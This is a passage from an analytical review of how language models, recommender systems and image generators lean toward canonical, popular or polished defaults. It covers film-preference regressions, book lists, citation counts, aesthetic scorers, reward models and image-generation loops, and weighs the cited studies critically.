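| Era and votes | +0.638 | −0.801 | 1.44 | 40.5% |
| Era, votes and rating | +0.554 | −0.150 | 0.70 | 54.0% |

The coefficient for acclaimed-only films changes from negative to positive when votes enter the regression, because these films trail films with both kinds of success by less than expected from their vote counts. In the third regression, each extra unit of log votes goes with 0.235 standard deviations of extra strength. The median film with both kinds of success has 47 times as many votes as the median acclaimed-only film, a difference of about 3.85 in natural log units. Based on votes alone, acclaimed-only films should trail by 0.235 × 3.85, or about 0.9 standard deviations, but they trail by only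 about 0.2. Once the regression also allows for era, it puts their advantage at a given number of votes at 0.638.

The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. The regressions treat 1,600 scores as separate observations, but they come from only 200 films, each scored by eight models that tend to agree. If the models agreed perfectly, the true margins of error would be √8, or 2.8, times as wide. The initial −0.219 would then be indistinguishable from zero, although +0.638 would not. It is safer to say that acclaimed-only films go from roughly level to ahead. With medians so far apart, few films in the two sets can have similar numbers of votes, so the comparison at equal visibility relies heavily on the assumption that log votes have the same linear effect across their whole range.

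Jee and Shaw offer three readings of the reversal. The first is saturation, meaning that commercial success adds nothing once critics have honoured a film. By itself, this would predict a figure near zero at equal visibility, not a clear advantage for the acclaimed-only films. The second is coverage, meaning that models have seen too little text about obscure acclaimed films to rank them as high as their reputation warrants, and adjusting for votes corrects for this. The third and most speculative is a commercial discount, in which being a hit counts slightly against an acclaimed film. The researchers compare this to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's observation that people assert their tastes by rejecting those of others. But a choice between two films can't show whether it came from favouring one or rejecting the other.

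The difference may instead come from how the films were sampled. The films with both kinds of success could come from anywhere in the critics' 1,000, but the acclaimed-only films came from a top 500. The acclaimed-only films may therefore be more acclaimed on average, and none of the regressions includes a film's position on the list. This would also explain why they come out ahead when visibility is equal, which the coverage reading doesn't explain.

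### Votes, ratings and training text

The strongest evidence against a pure frequency account is that all eight models favored the critically acclaimed films over the box-office hits, even though the hits have about twelve times as many votes. This comparison doesn't rely on the regressions, but it assumes votes are a fair guide to pretraining exposure, because none of the companies publishes its training text.

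*Memorization* (2025) reports that, across 32 books, the number of reader ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with how much of a book a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could reproduce, which suggests that such counts track exposure only loosely. IMDb votes could also understate the exposure of acclaimed films, since critics, scholars and students write at length about films that few people rate. When Jee and Shaw added a second proxy, the number of edits to each film's Wikipedia page, the acclaimed-only advantage fell only from 0.638 to 0.544. However, edits and votes have a correlation of 0.93, so edits provide little independent evidence. The frequency account could hold only if votes misstated the relative exposure of the two sets by a factor of about twelve. That seems unlikely, but only direct counts, like those Mozafari and colleagues made for Olmo 3, could settle the question.

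Visibility, measured by votes, is still associated with greater strength in the last regression, though the effect is much smaller there (0.094 per unit of log votes).

User ratings are a more serious complication because they predict strength better than any other variable in the regressions. One extra rating point is associated with 0.714 standard deviations of extra strength. Adding ratings cuts the gap between acclaimed-only and successful-only films from 1.44 to 0.70, so some of the apparent influence of critics could instead reflect the opinions of IMDb users. But those users choose what to watch, and someone who seeks out *Pather Panchali* has probably read that it is a masterpiece, so its rating may partly reflect critical acclaim.

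The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models favour acclaimed films more than people do. *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), a news report on research at New York University, states that moviegoers' ratings don't necessarily match critics'. A general audience might therefore choose the hits more often, but testing this would require giving people the same pairs.

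The study also cannot show which stage of training produces the pattern, because all eight models are post-trained. Separating the effects of pretraining and preference tuning would require giving the same pairs to base models as well and comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B".

### Preferring and recommending

The four larger models also answered other versions of the question. Asking which film they "like more" or which is "closer to your taste" gave rankings much like the original, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. The fourth version was "You are recommending a film to a general audience. Which would you recommend?" Its rankings correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31.

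This result means that the models have no single ordering of films that they apply to every request. It doesn't make the first ranking meaningless, since a person can also love a slow film and recommend a livelier one to strangers. If "taste" means a default that carries over between kinds of question, the film study found it only among near-synonyms of "prefer". Someone who asks for a good film to watch tonight has specified neither the model's own preference nor a general audience. Jee and Shaw worry that critical acclaim could shape the answers to such ambiguous requests, but they didn't test any.

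Three similar wordings are also a small sample. Blumer and colleagues tried 50 paraphrases of "which do you prefer?" and found that the wording changed the models' preferences more than chance would explain. When asked which item they "would put first", the models favoured names that come earlier in the alphabet, which is understandable, but many other shifts had no obvious cause. The same models favoured larger numbers over smaller ones in 70% to 79% of pairs. A steady preference between two options is therefore weak evidence of aesthetic judgement.

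A better test of aesthetic judgement would hide the names. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave models Korean pop songs without titles and music videos without titles or sound. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). For videos by the same group, agreement among 28 model configurations ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, depending on the group. For songs, agreement among six configurations ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. Models can therefore agree on what they see without a title, though they may have recognised some famous videos. Jee and Shaw propose a similar test for films, with plot summaries in place of titles and years. If the advantage of acclaimed films vanished, that would suggest the models had been responding to the films' reputations rather than their stories.

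## Book lists, recommendations and citations

Jee and Shaw gave their models two films at a time, but a person who wants something to read usually names no candidates, so the model has to supply the titles. Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, counted the titles that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama supplied. They asked for between 5 and 100 titles at a time, in plain requests such as "Name 20 books" and "Can you recommend 50 fiction books?" Some requests didn't describe the books, while others asked for "fiction", "classic", "literary canon", "Western literary canon" or "global literary canon" books.

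### The canon in the models' lists

The models produced 30,302 author-title pairs but only 2,238 different titles. Half of the titles appeared no more than twice, while the ten most frequent made up 14% of all mentions. *Pride and Prejudice* was the top title for every model, with 652 mentions in total. *The Great Gatsby* (489), *To Kill a Mockingbird* (443), *1984* (418) and *Don Quixote* (391) came next.

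This ranking reflects instructions as well as defaults, because four of the six kinds of request asked for classics or for the canon. The requests with no description are a better test of the defaults. They produced the widest range of titles, and popular books such as *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* reached the top ten only for these requests and the "fiction" requests. But half of their top ten was still firmly canonical. Short answers are probably narrower than these figures suggest, because lists of 100 account for more than half of all the titles requested, and a model has to go well beyond its first choices to fill 100 places.

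Toro Isaza and Kopp compared the models' choices with the lists of two American defenders of the traditional canon, William Bennett (1984), later the US education secretary, and the critic Harold Bloom (1994). Women make up 16% of Bennett's list and 5% of Bloom's, but 41% of the authors the models named. Some of this difference comes from the method, because several prompts asked only for books published after 2000, which neither list could include. The 41% also counts each author once, regardless of how often the models named them. On average, the models mentioned each man 1.6 times as often as each woman, so women received only about 31% of all mentions.

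White authors made up 78% of the total, compared with 96% on Bennett's list and 97% on Bloom's. Americans made up 52% and Britons 20%, whereas both older lists are mainly Western European. How skewed these figures look depends on what they are compared with. The United States also accounts for 52% of new book registrations worldwide, but Britain accounts for only 3%. Among the American authors, 77% were white, which is higher than the white share of the US population (58%) but lower than one estimate for authors published there in 2018 (89%).

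The clearest failure came when the prompt asked for a "global literary canon" instead of a "literary canon". The share of authors with a non-Western nationality rose only from 14% to 20%, and just two of the top ten works came from outside Europe and the United States: *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and *The Epic of Gilgamesh*.

Toro Isaza and Kopp expected the lists to favour the kinds of people who build the models, but they could not test this. They think the most likely cause is English training text that keeps discussing the same few authors. All their prompts were in English, and all their models came from American companies. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) gives lists that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produced in several languages. Its English list contains seven of the ten titles that Toro Isaza and Kopp later found most often. Its Chinese list consists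 entirely of Chinese works, starting with *Journey to the West*. The model's exposure to books discussed in each language could explain the English and Chinese lists, but it hardly explains the French list, which has only two French authors, Jules Verne and Alexandre Dumas, alongside Austen, Dickens, Melville and Orwell. With one list per language, this is only weak evidence that English-language reputations carry over into some other languages.

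### Recommendations for a particular person

A recommender system chooses items for a user based on that user's history. Collaborative filtering suggests what people with similar histories liked, and content-based filtering suggests items with similar attributes, such as genre or author. Such systems have shown popularity bias for decades. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, pointed out that language models might well share it, since popular items probably appeared more often in their training data. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2023) had already listed it among the models' known biases. But Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, cite work in which language-model recommenders showed less popularity bias than traditional ones,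 and careful prompting reduced it further.

In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the books, music or films that about 3,800 users had liked and asked for 50 recommendations for each user. They checked the first ten against items they had held back from that user's history.

The table compares GPT-4 with a system that always recommends the most popular items and with the most accurate conventional system of each type. Accuracy (measured by nDCG) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when held-back items appear near the top of the list. Mean popularity is the average number of recorded user interactions per recommended item. The long-tail share is the proportion of recommendations from the less popular part of the catalogue. Coverage, a measure of diversity, is the number of different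 items the system recommended across all users.

| Data | Recommender | Accuracy | Mean popularity | Long-tail share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Most popular | 0.009 | 138 | 0% | 17 |
| | Collaborative | 0.038 | 44 | 33% | 1,888 |
| | Content-based | 0.048 | 7 | 59% | 1,510 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.093 | 40 | 24% | 1,004 |
| Music | Most popular | 0.101 | 348 | 0% | 27 |
| | Collaborative | 0.315 | 153 | 7% | 831 |
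| | Content-based | 0.280 | 135 | 9% | 923 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.283 | 102 | 13% | 944 |
| Films | Most popular | 0.149 | 182 | 0% | 40 |
| | Collaborative | 0.283 | 100 | 6% | 744 |
| | Content-based | 0.215 | 127 | 1% | 438 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.182 | 96 | 8% | 553 |

On all three datasets, GPT-4's recommendations had a lower mean popularity than those of the best collaborative system, by a large margin for music and a small one for books and films. For books, however, the collaborative system drew more of its recommendations from the long tail than GPT-4 did and covered nearly twice as many titles, and the content-based system's recommendations were far more obscure than either's. Language models are therefore less biased toward popular items than some conventional recommenders, but not all. Di Palma and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 leans less on popular items than GPT-3.5 does, but their figures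 support this only for books. For music and films, GPT-4's recommendations had a slightly higher mean popularity.

GPT-4 ranked first on books for novelty, which is meant to show whether users receive relevant items they would probably not have found on their own. The two novelty measures count only relevant recommendations and give more weight to less popular ones. However, GPT-4's lead in novelty mostly reflects its lead in accuracy. The 14 systems tested on books rank in almost the same order on both, and random recommendations, which are the most obscure, have the lowest novelty scores.

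Requests for recommendations for users with short histories are the closest to the open requests that reveal a model's default. Di Palma and colleagues tested GPT-4 on users with ten interactions or fewer. For films, its recommendations had a mean popularity of 103, compared with 65 for the collaborative system, but the published precision scores imply that this test included only about 13 users, so the difference could easily be chance. For books and music, GPT-4's recommendations were less popular than the collaborative system's.

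The accuracy scores may also be unreliable, because GPT-4 may have been trained on the test data. Di Palma and colleagues cite another study's estimate that GPT-4 had memorised 81% of a related film dataset. Both models are several generations old, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, tested models on more than 38,000 questions about products and films, each with four or ten options. Models did some parts of a recommender's job well. For example, GPT-4o mini correctly identified which products people buy together on 75% of questions, when guessing would get 10%. But when models had to match users with items as a trained recommender does, none got more than 13% right, and guessing would again get 10%.

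Less popular films made up 40.0% of the models' wrong answers and 15.4% of their right ones, which Hu interprets as popularity bias. For products, the gap was much smaller (44.5% and 38.6%). If these figures describe the films the models should have picked, they show that models do worse on obscure films. For example, if half of all answers were right, the models would have got about 59% right on popular films and 28% on the others. This gap in knowledge matches a finding by Chang and colleagues that GPT models predict a book's publication date more accurately when they have memorised the book, but it doesn't show that the models replace obscure films with famous ones. In one of Hu's examples, GPT-4o had to choose the film most like the police thriller *Training Day*. It passed over *S.W.A.T.* for *Shabd*, a little-known Indian romance, on the grounds that *Shabd* and *Training Day* were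 both dramas.

### Matching a user's own taste for popular items

Mean popularity can't show whether a system recommends too many popular items, because some people mostly like hits. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the popularity of each user's recommendations with that of the user's history. Suppose half of a user's recommendations have fewer than 500 plays. If half of the songs in the user's history do too, the two match at that point. If 70% do, the recommendations are too popular for this user, and if 30% do, they are too obscure. The researchers repeat this comparison at several points along the popularity range and average the squared differences to get a mismatch score for each user.

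Their correction method, SPREE, reduces this mismatch without retraining the recommender. They tested it on a conventional system that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read a sequence of items instead of words. As the network reads a history, it computes lists of numbers called activations. The researchers fed it artificial histories made up only of popular items, then others made up only of niche items, and took the difference between the average activations. This difference, v, gives a direction from popular to niche. A small regression model, f, then estimates from a user's activations, x, how far the recommendations are from the user's own level of popularity, with a positive value if they are too popular. SPREE replaces x with

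x + λ f(x) v,

where λ sets the overall strength. Users whose recommendations are too popular get a push towards niche items, and users whose recommendations are too obscure get a push the other way.

SPREE reduced the mismatch by 4% on visits to places in Tokyo, by 16% and 9% on two film datasets and by 9% on beer ratings. The researchers used the strongest setting that reduced the system's accuracy by no more than 10%. These gains are modest, but pushing every user towards niche items by the same amount more than doubled the mismatch on the Tokyo data and the smaller film dataset, and helped only on the larger film dataset. On three of the four datasets, the unadjusted system's recommendations were already too obscure for the average user, so penalising popularity for everyone would serve users worse.

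SPREE treats a person's history as a record of what they want. But people can only choose from what they have come across, and earlier recommendations may have shaped what they came across. The method also needs a history and access to the system's activations. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good book usually provides no history, so there is nothing to match. Schirmer and colleagues also did not test a language model.

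### Scientific references

A researcher who asks a model for references also lets the model choose which papers to suggest, and citation databases show how prominent each of those papers already is. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that models favour highly cited papers even more strongly than people do.

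*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields and kept those that matched real papers. Depending on the model, the median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the median paper in these fields had between 50 and 100. The two highest medians came from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, small models from OpenAI.

These numbers don't show that models exaggerate the prominence of famous papers, because the fair baseline is the reference lists that human authors write, not the median paper in a field. Imagine a field with nine papers that have 50 citations each and one that has 1,000. The famous paper receives 69% of the 1,450 citations. A model that matched these frequencies would name it 69% of the time, so the model's median reference would have 1,000 citations, while the median paper in the field has 50.

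Leaving out invented references could also raise the median citation counts. If a model is more likely to get the details of an obscure paper wrong, its attempts to cite obscure papers will often be excluded. The two models that invented references most often, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also had the lowest median citation counts among their real references. This may be because models can avoid mistakes by citing papers they have seen mentioned many times. If so, reducing invented references might make the remaining references more conventional.

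### Is the consensus choice a mistake?

*The Super-Canon Problem*, an undated essay, argues that consensus recommendations do harm even when they are right. The essayist's first album by the punk band the Ramones was *Greatest Hits Live*, a late concert recording that no one would suggest as a starting point. ChatGPT, the essayist writes, will name *Rocket to Russia* as the band's best album and never suggest the live one. The essayist agrees that *Rocket to Russia* is the best but objects to a "super-canon", a single version of critical opinion that everyone can get instantly.

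The essayist assumes that most of the best new art combines older work in unexpected ways, which depends on people coming to that work by unusual routes. The essayist heard the Ramones' classic studio records differently from most fans because the records sounded tame after the fast, harsh live album. Similarly, musicians such as the duo 100 gecs drew on pop-punk and nu metal, which the essayist's circle of serious listeners looked down on. If everyone starts with the same acclaimed albums, fewer people will make such connections.

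The evidence for this is mostly personal experience, and some of it suggests the opposite. Long before chatbots existed, the essayist used the review site Allmusic to find each artist's top-rated album, and still discovered odd records. The essayist also presents AI as the latest step in a long process that includes creative-writing degrees and streaming algorithms, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. The essayist predicts that sameness will make people want unusual voices, which would offset some of the damage.

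The case for recommending the consensus choice is that a model often knows nothing about the person asking. Suppose 60% of newcomers to a band would enjoy only its most acclaimed album and 40% would enjoy only a stranger one. Recommending the acclaimed album to everyone pleases 60%, while recommending each album at random in those proportions pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Random variety therefore makes the average answer worse. But the fixed recommendation always fails the same 40%, and if everyone follows it, nobody discovers the other album. Answers that are good individually can together narrow what people hear, so supporters and critics of the consensus choice are partly judging different things.

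Whether the familiar choice is a good answer also depends on the request. *Rocket to Russia* is a reasonable answer to a request for the best Ramones album. A mostly British and American list is a poor answer to a request for the global canon, and a famous paper is a poor reference if a less famous one supports the claim better. In the last two cases, the familiar choice fails the individual user too. The conflict is sharpest when a model gives only one title, because a list of five has room for both *Rocket to Russia* and the live album.

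## Image generators: famous artists' names and the polished default look

Researchers can count the titles a model gives when asked for a book, but an image generator's defaults are harder to list because they are subjects, colours, lighting and finish. People who want a different look often add an artist's name to the prompt. In 2022, one of the most popular names was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. He is much less renowned than painters whose work hangs in museums.

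Stability AI openly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Users who added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt got "an epic medieval scene with magic and dragons", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. The website Lexica, which collected more than 10 million images and prompts, recorded about 93,000 uses of his name. That was about ten times the totals for Vincent van Gogh, Pablo Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci, according to Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It*. These counts measure what users asked for rather than the model's default style, but the name probably wouldn't have spread if it had no effect on the pictures.

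Rutkowski's name is powerful even though it appears in few captions in a sample of Stable Diffusion's training data. The writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison made the sample searchable, and Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* gives its size as 12,096,835 images. Baio's analysis found Rutkowski's name in 15 captions, compared with 9,268 for Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whose name appeared more often than any other artist's.

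### From a name to a picture

Stable Diffusion contains two networks that different groups can train on different data. The first, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The second starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, using the encoder's numbers as a guide at each step. The second network never receives the words, so an artist's name can affect the picture only through the numbers the encoder assigns to it.

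The encoder in version 1 came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. OpenAI kept its training pairs private, so they may have included many Rutkowski pictures that the searchable sample lacked. The encoder can also give similar numbers to different phrases. If "Greg Rutkowski" gets numbers close to those for "epic fantasy painting", his name will draw on what the second network learned from thousands of fantasy paintings by other people.

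Direct evidence of such sharing comes from actors' names. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found only 172 training pictures of Thandiwe Newton under that spelling, yet Stable Diffusion produced a much better likeness of her than of other people with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures appeared under "Thandie Newton", and the encoder's numbers for the two spellings had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so prompts with the rarer spelling drew on what the model had learned from the common one.

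In November 2022, Stable Diffusion 2 replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP, an encoder developed by LAION, the German nonprofit that had also compiled the training images. Rutkowski's name then stopped working in prompts. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this to how the new version encodes data and denied that the company had filtered out artists. The Algorithmic Bridge likewise explains that the artworks were still in the data, but the encoder no longer connected them with the names.

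This is close to a natural experiment, but not a clean one, because version 2 also had a stricter filter against sexual images. Two weeks later, version 2.1 kept the new encoder but loosened the filter. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the new version "brings back many of the old prompts", but didn't specify whether those included artists' names. The encoder is still the best explanation for what happened to Rutkowski's name, but the filter may account for some of what users lost.

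### How many pictures a style takes

Verma and colleagues studied how many of an artist's pictures a generator needs in its training data before it can imitate the artist's style, a number they call the imitation threshold. They compared artists who already had different numbers of pictures in the training data. The ideal experiment would train many copies of a model, each with a different number of one artist's pictures, but it would cost an estimated 10 million dollars per artist.

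The researchers took two sets of 400 artists, one classical and one modern, and had Stable Diffusion make 1,000 images in each artist's style. A separate network measured how closely these resembled the artist's training pictures. The researchers then sorted the artists by their number of training pictures and looked for the first point where the average resemblance jumped. In versions 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 112 pictures for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. In version 2.1, it came at 185 and 241. An art expert rated images for 20 of the artists, and the ratings matched the threshold's prediction for 19 of them.

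The method assumes, not quite correctly, that every picture counts equally and that all artists are equally easy to imitate. In a parallel test on faces, Stable Diffusion failed to reproduce Cacee Cobb, an American celebrity with 706 training pictures, probably because she was alone in only six of them. The higher thresholds in version 2.1 are consistent with the idea that its encoder handles names less well. The researchers checked this by comparing five releases of version 1, all with the same encoder, and found nearly identical thresholds for politicians' faces. But those releases were also trained on the same images, so the check can't separate the encoder's effect from that of the data.

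Rutkowski's 15 captions are well below the modern threshold of 198, but they come from a sample of about 1 in 190 of the 2.3 billion English-captioned images that Verma and colleagues searched. If his name were equally common throughout, it would appear in about 2,850 captions. On average, only 60% of captions that name an artist or person belong to a picture of the right kind, which would leave about 1,700, still well above the threshold. The sample includes only images with high predicted aesthetic scores, so his finished, dramatic paintings may be overrepresented in it. They would have to be more than eight times as common in the sample as in the full set for his total to fall below the threshold.

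The case shows that a name's usefulness in prompts is only loosely tied to how many of the artist's pictures were in the training data, though it doesn't prove that a generator can learn a style from 15 pictures. Van Gogh had about 213,000. Imitation tends to improve as the count rises, but once a few hundred pictures have made a name usable, its popularity in prompts depends on what people want to make.

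### Who rated the pictures

Most prompts don't name an artist, and the choice of training images matters more for these prompts. Stable Diffusion's developers relied on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that uses CLIP's numerical representation of an image to estimate how highly people would rate it from 1 to 10. LAION used it to sort billions of web images into overlapping sets: 600 million that scored 5 or higher, 12 million at 6 or higher and 625,000 at 6.5 or higher. The developers used the first set in training Stable Diffusion 1, and Baio and Willison searched the second.

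Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to three collections.

| Collection | Images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an online contest site, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Members of the site | 201 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Web images, many with logos or text | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

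Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder and a high school teacher, built the predictor alone. He said in a video that he weighted the collections by what looked best to him. The contest ratings differ from the others because members judged how well a photograph met a theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest isn't comparable with a 6 in another. In the AI-generated collection, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, and its documentation includes a warning that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

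None of these people were art critics, and the scores don't follow critical acclaim. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painting:

| Artist | Median score | Works | Works scoring 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 762 | 1 |
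| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 107 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 479 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted Paris streets and are much less influential than the other three. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes were the highest-scoring genres, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. But the result for cityscapes may largely reflect Cortès and Blanchard. Only 539 cityscapes scored that high, and the two painters made 70% of them if all their high-scoring works are cityscapes.

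The predictor gave similar results on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and 55 of those were by Hokusai and Hiroshige, the Japanese landscape printmakers. Both are prestige sources, so acclaim doesn't count against a picture either. No African, Islamic or ancient Egyptian work reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a Western bias, but part of the gap comes from the medium. The African, Islamic and Egyptian collections include many three-dimensional objects, and only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5.

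The effect on Stable Diffusion depends on the cut-off. Picasso, Warhol and Dalí all have medians above 5, the cut-off for version 1, so more than half of their WikiArt pictures would have passed. Slightly more than half of the abstract paintings, which have a median of 4.94, would have been removed. At a cut-off of 6.5, almost none of these pictures would remain. Developers often fine-tune generators on images that pass this higher cut-off, which can strengthen the first filter's mild preference. Some researchers also use the same score to grade the generated pictures.

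### Rewarding the same look

Newer scorers learn from people's choices between pairs of images. Developers use them as reward models for image generators, just as they use reward models for text generators. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested what happens when such a score conflicts with the user's request.

Researchers took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite them to include qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, gloom or faded colour. Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the altered caption. The researchers then checked which picture the scorers rated higher when given the altered caption. One altered caption described a barely visible red bus on a dark, lonely street. HPSv3, a widely used scorer, gave 14.56 to the conventionally attractive picture and 11.89 to the one that matched the altered caption.

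Across all the pairs, HPSv3 gave the better match the higher score only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. CLIP, which isn't trained on preferences, did so 91% of the time, which rules out the explanation that the captions were too complicated for a small network. PickScore, which is trained on human choices as HPSv3 is, reached 85%, so preference-trained scorers vary a good deal. The language model that rewrote the captions also labelled the better match in each pair, and its labels agreed well with human judges' choices.

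The next table gives average HPSv3 scores for the generators' own pictures, each scored against the plain caption. A large drop means the generator made its pictures less polished than usual when prompted to do so.

| Generator | Plain caption | Altered caption | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned on an earlier HPS scorer) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
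| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

The comparison of Flux Dev with DanceFlux is the most useful, because DanceFlux is a retrained version of Flux Dev. Tuning raised the score of ordinary pictures by 1.7 points and that of deliberately unattractive ones by 3.7. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture for the altered caption matched the request no better than its picture for the plain one. Tuning also made Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures glossier, but it didn't clearly reduce how often they followed the altered caption. Nano Banana's default is about as polished as Flux Dev's, but Nano Banana departs from its default much more readily, so a polished default is a separate problem from an inability to produce anything else, as it is in text.

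Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures average 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. Some 10,000 other artworks also scored well below AI-generated images. The scoring models learned mainly from photographs and AI images, so the low scores may result as much from unfamiliar material as from the style. Either way, training on these scores discourages such art, and a generator's default pictures can be ones that nobody in particular admires. In the film study, by contrast, language models ranked critics' favourites above popular hits.

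### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

In July 2025, the image company Krea and Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes Flux, released FLUX.1 Krea, a version meant to avoid what users call the "AI look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes that look as oversaturated. Krea blamed the scorers that developers share. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes Krea's finding that LAION's predictor favoured women, blurred backgrounds, very soft textures and bright images. Krea accepted using such tools to remove bad pictures but not to choose good ones, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring pictures also selects for these features.

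Krea's second argument is that averaging raters' scores can favour a picture that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half of the raters love stark, grainy photographs and the other half love lush, colourful paintings. Each group gives its favourite a 9 and the other group's a 2, so both pictures average 5.5. A smooth, symmetrical picture that everyone rates 6 beats them both, so a generator trained on the average score will learn to make pictures like that one. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's account, lists the results of such compromises as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a narrower range of colour.

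To avoid the polished look, Krea started from a raw version of Flux that didn't yet have it, then trained the model on fewer than a million carefully chosen pictures and on preferences that reflected one artistic direction. Krea and Flux's developer both call the result "opinionated". In tests by Guo and colleagues, it followed prompts for unattractive images better than any other Flux model. Because it had a different starting point from Flux Dev, the comparison doesn't show whether the raw model or the more consistent preferences caused the improvement.

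An opinionated model still has a narrow default, but it reflects the taste of a few people at one company instead of the average of many raters. Krea's next model aimed for a wider range of styles. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe using aesthetic scores to discard extremely poor images, but not to repeat the best ones in the training data. They also removed AI-generated pictures from pretraining, because even a small share of them shifted the model's output. They still needed a general aesthetic score in the last stage of training, alongside separate scores for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding deformed hands.

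The same report identifies another source of sameness, the language model that expands a user's short prompt into a detailed description for the image model. When the researchers trained this expander to produce high-scoring pictures, it tended to settle on one safe house style. They added a reward for visual variety among the pictures from one prompt. Variety soon collapsed when they gradually reduced the reward, so they kept the reward throughout training. The report gives no measurements for this, but the observation matters because expanded prompts can narrow the look of the pictures even when the image model has a wide range.

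### Where image loops end up

Another way to find defaults is to let the models run without human guidance. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. Stable Diffusion generated an image from a prompt, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers started with 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs.

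One run began with a prime minister studying strategy papers before a military action, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room with nobody in it. Other runs ended at stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and call the result "visual elevator music". The scenes recur across runs, like the lighthouses that Hamilton and Mimno found in half of their model-written stories. None of the scenes is a famous work, and no particular artist's style dominates.

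Temperature made little difference. At every setting, the final descriptions had a cosine distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from the early ones, so almost nothing of the original subject remained. The count of 12 groups is less reliable, because it comes from a clustering method that divides any collection into groups and a rule of thumb for when to stop adding more. The procedure gave roughly 15 to 20 groups for each temperature separately, but only 12 for all 700 runs together. Overlap between temperatures could explain why the total didn't grow, but not why it was lower than the count for each temperature.

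A loop also magnifies small tendencies. If each round had a 5% chance of landing on a stock scene, and runs never left one, 64% of runs would be stuck after 20 rounds and more than 99% after 100. The experiment therefore shows which scenes the models tend to produce but exaggerates how often a single request would produce them. Loops can also leave a stock scene. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a few loops that ran for 1,000 rounds stayed on one scene for hundreds of rounds and then suddenly switched to another.

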